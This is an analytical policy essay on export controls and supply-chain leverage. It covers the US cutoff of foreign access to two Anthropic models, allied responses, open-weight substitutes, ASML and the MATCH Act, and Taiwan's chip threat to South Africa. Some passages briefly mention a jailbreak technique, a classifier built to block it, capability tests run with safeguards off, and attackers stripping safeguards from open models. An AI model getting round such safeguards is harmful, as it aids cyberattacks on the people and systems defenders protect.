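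Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking. It had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China, but applying one to a running model was new and legally doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's parameters or code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

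These doubts did little to help foreign users. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, when the models had already been offline for eleven days.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter (one week, according to Mayer Brown's update), Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5 only. 9to5Mac reported that the exemption cleared the model for more than 100 American institutions. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of controls and says Fable 5 also returned on 30 June, but Anthropic's announcement says access returned on 1 July.

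### What restored access

The direct cause was almost certainly a deal between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It works in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the talks.

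The government had its own reasons to settle. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift the restrictions, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign customers may therefore have had some influence because they could leave, though the risk of losing them had not stopped the government from issuing the order.

### What allied governments tried

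Allied governments mostly asked for access. The British prime minister's office pressed the White House for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also held talks with the White House. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join Project Glasswing. The Next Web lists ENISA among the users that lost access, but also says its access was still under discussion days before the order, so ENISA may never have had the model.

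At the G7 summit in mid-June, French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on getting access to the most advanced models through "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) said that if the Americans did not want China to catch up with US and European technology, trusted partners should exchange innovations. This argument came close to using Europe's place in the supply chain as leverage, but it was an offer to cooperate, with no threat to withhold anything.

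There is no public evidence that any allied government threatened to hold back machines, chips, materials or data centre space. On 23 June, while the models were still offline, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for building chip, AI and mineral supply chains without China, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). Washington presumably wanted them in the alliance, so they had an opportunity to ask for something in return. They may have raised model access in private, but there is no public sign that they made it a condition of joining. The crisis was only eleven days old, and preparations for joining may have been too far advanced to add new conditions.

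Their restraint does not show that a threat would have failed. Withholding new lithography machines would have taken months to hurt the United States, and the cutoff lasted less than three weeks. The stakes were also low. OpenAI's comparably capable GPT-5.5 remained available in Europe, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) predicted on 19 June that the two withdrawn models would probably return. Few governments would risk American retaliation to get a model back slightly sooner. A cutoff that covered every American model and lasted a year would be a much better test.

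Allies did not regain equal access in July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking them from the most powerful models and that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access again. Anthropic was continuing a plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Later in July, a CNBC story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

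The US administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them for dangerous capabilities, but dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's skill at testing may have made it useful to Washington. However, the newspaper mentions no British threat or offer, so the reversal is weak evidence of leverage.

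### Was it a kill switch?

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their technology. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe said it disproved the claim that the United States would never cut off digital services to Europe.

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the order was probably a security measure and that there is no evidence of a deliberate attack on Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When that failed, they needed a legal power they could use at once. Export control law covers foreigners' access to American technology but gives no clear basis for banning Americans from using an American model at home, which is why, Christakis concludes, the order singled out foreigners.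 American users also lost the models, which would be an odd result if the aim had been to hurt Europe.

He also considers the alternatives. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to banning a product already on sale. The United States also has no recall power for AI models like the one it has for medicines.

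This argument is persuasive for the events of 12 June. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* also reports that a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort". The argument is less persuasive for the weeks that followed. On 26 June American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 while allied governments were still waiting, and Britain had already asked for an exemption without success. A government concerned only with security could have treated a British cyber-defence agency much like an American one. Christakis himself objects that the order restricted access by nationality, so it blocked a French defender of a power grid but would not have blocked an American criminal.

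Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, and it is real even if Washington has no hostile motive. But the motive affects how an ally should respond. If officials are worried about a jailbreak, better safeguards can satisfy them, as they apparently did here, while a threat over chipmaking machines would not make the model safer. If Washington withholds models to win trade concessions, a counter-threat makes more sense.

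### Guarantees of access

Preparing for a cutoff can also strengthen a state's own threats. In the earlier bargaining example, R was the harm from the leading state's retaliation. Losing access to models could be a large part of R, so a state with a good substitute has less to fear when it uses its chokepoint.

Better contracts are the cheapest precaution. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their suppliers' contracts and make contingency plans, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend clauses on notice and transition. But a contract cannot override an order from the developer's own government, and a developer with 90 minutes to comply can give its customers little notice.

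A useful guarantee would therefore have to come from the leading state. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. They also suggest bringing supply chain strengths such as ASML's lithography and TSMC's chipmaking into these negotiations. Using a chokepoint this way seems more promising than threatening to use it during a crisis, because the supplier can offer reliable deliveries in return for reliable access.

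Guarantees of access to foreign technology may require major concessions and still not last. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American technology. The 18 allies in the top tier of the US Diffusion Framework had their formal privileges for four months before a new administration rescinded the rule.

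Allies that do not trust such assurances may build their own systems, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar duplication in frontier AI. They consider assurances even less credible for AI, because private firms own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

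The comparison holds only for building the first system, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years while a frontier model can fall behind within months. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold cut each year. A state that could afford a tenth of a leading developer's compute would need about two years to match that developer's current model, ignoring cheaper hardware. If the cost trend continued, the leaders would by then be spending about twelve times as much on a training run. Even a joint project among several states would have to keep spending to stay close.

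### Running models at home

A state that cannot train a frontier model can still run a weaker one on its own hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic inference capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The operator could use an open-weight model or license a closed one. Licensing requires the developer to hand over the model's parameters, which it may be reluctant to do. Rozenshtein points out that American law can control the export of parameters much more easily than API access.

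Models that a state runs domestically still depend on foreign suppliers. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A new data centre may free a government from an American cloud provider but leave it dependent on American chips. That is still an improvement, because installed chips keep working if deliveries stop, so the state would fall behind only gradually as its hardware aged.

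Britain is trying something like this. Its public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of processing speed) in a year. The main supercomputer in that effort, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. With this much computing power, Britain can run and test models but can't train one that competes with the leaders.

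### Open-weight models as a substitute

The harm from a cutoff depends on the frontier premium, which is how much more useful the best models are than cheaper or open alternatives. A test in July 2026 gave a good measure of this premium for cyber work. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A week later, Britain's AISI and the American CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise.

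In one test, models tried to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. The testers also put the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
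|---|---|---|
| Flaws through which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Defenders need much the same skills as attackers to find flaws first, so a country that had to fall back on Kimi K3 would have noticeably weaker cyber defences. But the table probably overstates what an ordinary customer would lose, because the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which block many of these requests in normal use. The overall score is also imprecise because it comes from a single benchmark. For most other work, the loss would probably be smaller. AI Frontiers argues that, apart from some cyber defence, most tasks in the European economy do not need the most capable models.

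Users who download an open model's parameters still need the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the model, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Many users will therefore rent even an open model from a cloud company, and a government can order that company to stop offering it.

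States could lose access to Chinese models hosted on American clouds. After reports in July that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group representing 179 founders and companies urged officials to preserve access to open models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a separate defence of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of open models and enough chips to run them.

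Reliance on Chinese open models is the other weak point. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing new models, and the ones already in use would gradually become outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, suggest that China might do so if someone used its models to attack Chinese interests. CEPA, a think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of open models, which is largely true of models already stored on a user's own servers. Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that both leading states were already tightening their control over frontier models by July.

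Open models also help attackers, who can download the parameters and remove the safeguards. In the joint tests, Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. A country cut off from the best closed models could therefore face attackers whose tools are as good as its own.

Because each option can fail, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining them. A country would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different leading states, keep an open-weight model on domestic hardware, and regularly practise switching over. This may be nearly as good as uninterrupted access for a ministry that uses AI to draft documents, but a cyber-defence agency would still lose its best tools on the first day of a cutoff.

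## Lithography machines: the Dutch case

The Netherlands has one of the strongest chokepoints of any non-leading state, because ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines. If the Dutch government can't bargain with that position, a state with a weaker one should expect even less leverage. The case is unusually well documented because the United States has been pressing the Dutch since 2019 to limit ASML's sales to China.

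### What an EUV machine does

To print one layer of a chip, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light. The lithography machine then shines light through a patterned mask, or bounces light off it, to project the pattern onto the coating. The factory washes away the soft parts of the coating and etches the silicon underneath with a corrosive chemical. It then strips off the remaining coating and begins the next layer.

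Finer patterns require light with a shorter wavelength. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can make chips from the 40-nanometre to the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and beyond.

EUV light is very hard to produce. A laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each droplet twice and heating it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source has more than 450,000 components, according to Dylan. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the source in San Diego with lasers from the German firm Trumpf. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors that each have hundreds of layers only nanometres thick. Only Zeiss, also a German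 firm, makes these mirrors.

ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and the chipmaker Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss formed their own in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the Japanese lithography companies, while ASML received a licence to make EUV machines. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. From then on, no other lithography company had access to the American patents.

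A new competitor would have to repeat research that cost tens of billions of dollars. In ASML's early years, Dutch subsidies paid for about half of its research budget. Canon has worked for years on a different method, nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. But it has not solved the problem of keeping the stamps' tiny features intact through repeated use.

The same history gives the United States leverage over ASML. The company makes EUV machines under a licence from the Department of Energy, and its largest research site outside Europe is the former Silicon Valley Group campus in Connecticut. A subsidiary in San Jose develops the tools that find defects on EUV wafers. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) adds that precision components come from the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and that Europe accounted for less than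 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems that year and had sales of €32.7 billion, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (ABC News, 2026).

### How American rules apply to a Dutch machine

ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, so Dutch law governs their export, but the United States can also apply its own law to them in two ways.

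One American export rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts and software make up enough of its value. The threshold, called the de minimis level, is normally 25 percent for goods going to China. If a $60 million Dutch machine contains $6 million of controlled American parts, the American share is 10 percent, so ASML needs no American licence. If Washington lowers the threshold to 0 percent, ASML needs a licence for a machine with even one controlled part.

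The other is the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which can apply to a machine because of how its parts were made. ASML's machines contain many chips, and chip designers mostly use American software. To escape the rule, ASML would therefore need electronics produced without American technology at any stage, and buying more parts in Europe would not ensure that.

ASML could hardly ignore these rules, because Washington could stop Cymer from shipping light sources out of San Diego. The Dutch still have some leverage, though, because the rules let the United States block a sale to China but not force ASML to deliver a machine to an American customer, and they don't provide a replacement for the machine.

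### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from exporting an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead. They can expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than these machines normally allow, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. In 2022 the Biden administration set out to restrict exports of DUV immersion machines too.

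| Date | Step | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports to China | 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | The two governments reach an unpublished deal | DUV immersion machines |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences | The most advanced DUV immersion machines (NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
| October 2023 | The US sets a 0 percent de minimis level | Less advanced models (including the NXT:1970i and 1980i), if meant for making advanced chips |
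| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires licences for the less advanced models | The same range of precision as the October 2023 rule |
| December 2024 | The US adds two new FDPRs | Re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The October 2022 rules hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, while their foreign competitors could still sell. Washington then asked its allies to adopt similar rules. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, insisted in November that her country was negotiating as a sovereign state, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded the deal later that month.

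The Dutch rules of June 2023 required a licence to export machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is a measure of how precisely a machine aligns each new pattern with the one below it. In September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping such machines until January 2024.

In October 2023 the United States unilaterally extended the limit to 2.4 nanometres, using the 0 percent threshold. This placed American controls on machines that Dutch law did not restrict. Eleven months later the Dutch government adopted the same limit, so the American rule no longer applied. The Dutch government thereby regained formal authority over the licences, though it had agreed to use that authority as Washington wished.

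### What the officials reported

The former officials Dylan interviewed were senior and had taken part in these negotiations. Dylan previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The published account, a preview of a longer paper, codes the interviewees' answers by theme but doesn't give their number, so it is better evidence of what officials were thinking than of how common each view was.

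The interviews suggest that the Netherlands would not have restricted DUV exports when it did without American pressure. One former US official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". But the Dutch seem to have had some influence over the terms. The Dutch rules came months after the deal, and licences then let ASML keep selling for several more months. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 percent. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

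Washington may also have made a concession before the talks began. In October 2022, Alan Estevez, the official in charge of American export controls, said that allies wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and called the new rules on American firms a "down payment". The rules also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines.

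Dylan gives less weight to all of this on closer inspection. The United States would not have restricted its own firms unless it expected the rules to slow Chinese chipmaking. The delay was part of a timetable the two sides had agreed in advance. The surge in sales surprised even the Dutch government, which revoked the licences for two of the models in January 2024, soon after Washington found out about the shipments. Chinese buyers who expected a ban also had good reason to order early, so part of the surge probably had nothing to do with Dutch diplomacy. The surge suggests that ASML used the time well, but it does not show that the Dutch government had leverage.

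Washington could have imposed the Foreign Direct Product Rule on ASML from the start. One former official said that this would have been "very easy" and that they "just chose not to", and another called the rule a "pistol on the table". When asked why they had held back, the American officials mostly cited the administration's commitment to its alliances. Some had worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken American controls in the long run. None of the officials mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation.

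### Failed or untried leverage

Dylan concludes that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage by itself, but the interviews show only that the Dutch government never threatened to withhold EUV machines. American officials therefore had no threat to weigh, and since nobody had raised retaliation in the negotiation, one would expect them not to mention it.

Leverage arguably doesn't require a spoken threat. Everyone in the talks knew that ASML had a monopoly, and in Dylan's view a chokepoint works through the risk that its owner might use it. That risk evidently didn't worry the Americans. One interviewee found Dutch retaliation "hard to imagine" and could not see the Dutch winning a cycle of tit for tat. Another thought retaliation would take more tolerance for risk than the Dutch had been prepared to show. These remarks are evidence that Washington would have doubted an explicit Dutch threat.

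But it would have doubted a threat made over sales of older machines to China. To win that dispute, the Dutch would have had to risk ASML's EUV business and retaliation from the United States, which protects them through NATO. Almost no government would do that to protect one line of exports, especially if it shared some of the security concerns behind the request. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the Dutch would have lost much more by carrying out the threat than by giving way. A dispute over something vital, such as a long cutoff from all American AI models, could turn out differently.

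The American attachment to alliances is also harder to separate from leverage than the coding of the interviews implies. An administration may value "voluntary cooperation" partly because it needs the cooperation. Dutch officials know ASML's products, issue its licences and can inspect its shipments, and Washington would find it harder to police sales without their help. Former officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as principled. I therefore take the interviews as good evidence that the Dutch had no active influence through fear, but as weak evidence about what would happen if they tried to create some.

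### Sovereignty through indispensability

Some European writers think the Dutch position is worth more than this record suggests. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describe a strategy of "sovereignty through indispensability", in which a country that can't make everything itself protects its freedom of action by supplying something others can't do without. As Casteels presents their argument, Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography machines out of China.

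Casteels accepts the logic but disputes who holds the leverage. Under EU law, member states decide on export licences, and Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time, so no single European authority can offer or withhold ASML's machines. The Netherlands would also find it much harder to replace American markets and components than the United States would to do without Dutch consent. If the Dutch withhold that consent, Washington can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), and the Dutch have no equivalent.

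The point about national authority is correct but probably not decisive, because governments can coordinate their decisions. Germany also has a stake, through Zeiss and Trumpf. A joint Dutch and German position would cover both the finished machine and the European parts that are hardest to replace, and the United States could no longer settle the matter with the Netherlands alone.

The more serious objection is that the dependence is lopsided, though this matters more in some disputes than in others. Washington has another way to stop a sale to China if the Dutch government won't consent, but it can't replace the machines themselves, which Intel and TSMC need for every new factory that makes leading-edge chips. ASML's indispensability should therefore give the Netherlands more leverage in a negotiation over future deliveries than in one over exports to a third country, but every major dispute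 so far has been over exports to China.

### The MATCH Act

The next of these disputes began on 2 April 2026, when Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains why DUV machines had become so important to these legislators: Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026, probably have over 300 in use, and make Huawei's Ascend AI chips with them. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers the machines the easiest chokepoint to control in the supply chain for Chinese AI.

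As introduced, the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to the bill's Senate sponsors, cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Casteels describes this as a wider FDPR that would apply to any machine with even one American component or piece of software. That would cover nearly everything ASML makes. The Biden administration had kept the FDPR as an option, whereas the bill would make its use automatic if a country refused to match the restrictions.

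The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's maintenance Chinese factories would produce more and more defective chips within 12 to 18 months. A servicing ban would therefore be slow to take full effect, and Chinese engineers would have time to learn to maintain the machines, or to take them apart and copy them. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but cutting off a customer who has money and no alternative usually does have that effect.

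Estimates of the cost to ASML vary with what they include. Servicing in China is usually estimated to bring in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or at most about 4 percent of ASML's sales. Dassen reportedly warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent, so his figure probably includes lost machine sales. That reduction would be nearly €5 billion, close to the low end of the €5 billion to €7 billion that the investment research firm Morningstar considers at risk. Morningstar also thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is strong. China made up 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts the share at about a fifth, presumably for a more recent period.

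China could also punish compliance. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, and observers expect it to restrict exports of raw materials if the bill passes. According to Dylan, the American de minimis rule was useful to the Dutch government in 2023 because the government could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice. The new decrees make that excuse less useful, because ASML could face Chinese penalties for obeying American law whatever the Dutch government says.

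### The Dutch response

By June, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). The pressure on ASML grew in July, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring. That month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

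In November the Dutch foreign ministry publicly rejected the bill, calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The same day, parliament backed a motion urging Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. Nearly all the parties present supported it, and only the far-right PVV's spokesman did not sign (ANP, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026).

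Parliament then wrote to Congress in early December, an unusual step for a legislature. The letter described semiconductors as the clearest example of transatlantic interdependence and warned that the bill replaced partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). The cabinet announced its own letter on 4 December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and said other European countries were ready to act with the Netherlands.

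These statements appeal to mutual dependence but don't threaten to use it. Sjoerdsma came closest to a threat on 26 November, when he said that if the bill became law, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures. This account is from Reuters, as cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Sjoerdsma was already working with the European Commission, Germany and France against the bill, so Casteels's objection that Washington deals with one capital at a time was less true by November than in July.

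The MATCH Act was still moving forward on 9 December. It had gained support during a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, had endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the act was too broad and might slip to 2027. But the text of the defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December, included a version of it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The article doesn't mention whether the 150-day deadline or the servicing ban survived. The House could vote within days, and Sjoerdsma was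 on his way to Washington for a last attempt to stop the measure.

Dutch lobbying may have helped soften the bill, but American critics also wanted it narrowed, and no public evidence shows which mattered more. In one respect 2026 is a better test than 2022 to 2024, because the bill's sponsors plainly do not share the Biden administration's reluctance to coerce allies. The Dutch also have more at stake this time, including control over their own export policy. Yet they have relied on persuasion and on other European governments, and have not publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines. This supports Dylan's view that the Dutch consider the risk too great, although nobody yet knows how Washington would respond.

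## Chip fabrication, memory and raw materials

The Dutch government has never publicly threatened to withhold ASML's machines, but other governments have gone further with the supplies they control. Taiwan announced chip controls against South Africa in 2025, Japan restricted sales of chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. For each country, it helps to ask what it controls, how soon a cutoff would hurt, who could replace the supply and what the country itself would lose.

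### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips and around 60 percent of all chips worldwide, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s Weaponization of Semiconductor Exports*. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which makes its dominance in fabrication harder to bypass. When TSMC began making Nvidia's AI processors in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

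A factory takes roughly three months to process an advanced wafer. If Taiwan stopped shipments, existing data centres would keep running and buyers would use up the chips in stock and in transit. After that, new data centres would have very little to install. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, and in July 2025 Samsung won a multi-year contract to make chips for Tesla. But a designer has to adapt a chip to each manufacturer's process, which usually takes more than a year, and neither company has nearly enough capacity to replace TSMC.

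A chip embargo would also do Taiwan great harm. The Diplomat puts the chip industry at around 14 percent of Taiwan's GDP, and most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers. Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons and hopes for its help against a Chinese invasion. In September 2025 the Trump administration declined to approve a military aid package of more than $400 million while it was seeking a trade deal with China, according to a Bloomberg story in BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025). Taiwan has a chokepoint, but it can hardly threaten Washington with an embargo because it could not withstand American escalation.

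Many Taiwanese expect their chip industry to protect them without Taiwan having to threaten anyone. They call it a "silicon shield" because a war that stopped the factories would hurt so many countries that some would have a reason to intervene. In a 2025 poll, over 60 percent of respondents thought the industry would protect Taiwan in this way. This protection depends on production staying in Taiwan, but Washington wants more chips made in the United States. Taiwan rejected an American proposal to split chip production equally between the two. It can gain goodwill by building new factories in the United States, but each one gives Washington slightly less reason to defend the island.

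### Taiwan's threat to South Africa

South Africa broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1998, but a 1997 agreement let Taiwan keep an office in Pretoria, the seat of government. In 2024 the South African government told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg. On 21 July 2025 it renamed the office and stopped classifying it as a foreign representation. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure.

On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would need its approval to ship 47 products, including memory and other chips, to South Africa (Tseng and Thompson, 2025, *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute*). According to a Singaporean newspaper report summarised by Chinascope, the ministry planned to issue no licences until the dispute over Taiwan's office in South Africa was resolved, so the measure would have amounted to a ban. Taiwan had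 joined the sanctions on Russia in 2022 but had never before unilaterally used its chips against another country.

Two days later the ministry shelved the plan because, the foreign ministry said, South Africa had just asked for talks. The controls never took effect. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025), officials had posted the notice only in the economics ministry's bulletin and had not yet sent it to the Cabinet's gazette, where it had to appear for two months before the controls could begin.

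At first this looked like a quick success, but the talks did not follow. South Africa proposed meeting in November 2025. Taiwan declined because Johannesburg was hosting the G20 summit that month and, according to a source in Focus Taiwan's *Taipei proposes talks with S. Africa in January over rep office* (2025), it feared that visiting Chinese officials would pressure South Africa. Taiwan suggested January instead and had received no official reply by late December. In July 2026 it was preparing to protest again because South Africa's online travel system listed it as "Taiwan, China" (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to protest 'Taiwan, China' name in South Africa's ETA system* (2026)). South African members of parliament backed the office's move to Johannesburg in October, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026).

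The office was still in Pretoria in November 2026, with its old sign and tax exemption. Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola told parliament that the move was not negotiable, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *南非要求“台湾代表处”迁址三年未果，双方陷僵局* (2026). But Taiwan owns the building, and the South African constitution protects property, which limits the government's power to force the office out. Property law has probably done more than the chip threat to keep the office in Pretoria.

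The threat was also very small. Taiwan had exported only about $4 million of the listed goods to South Africa in the previous year, equal to about 0.001 percent of the South African economy. In the earlier inequality, S + R < X < L, the supplier's lost sales (S) were almost zero, which made the threat believable. But the buyer's loss (L) was also almost zero, so South Africa had little reason to give up anything it valued, and it could offer talks without doing so.

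The $4 million figure understates how much South Africa depends on Taiwanese chips, because many of them arrive inside phones, cars and servers that other countries assemble. Taiwan's notice covered only direct shipments. To cover the chips inside these products, Taiwan would need a rule like the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, and few foreign manufacturers would obey it unless they feared losing their own supply.

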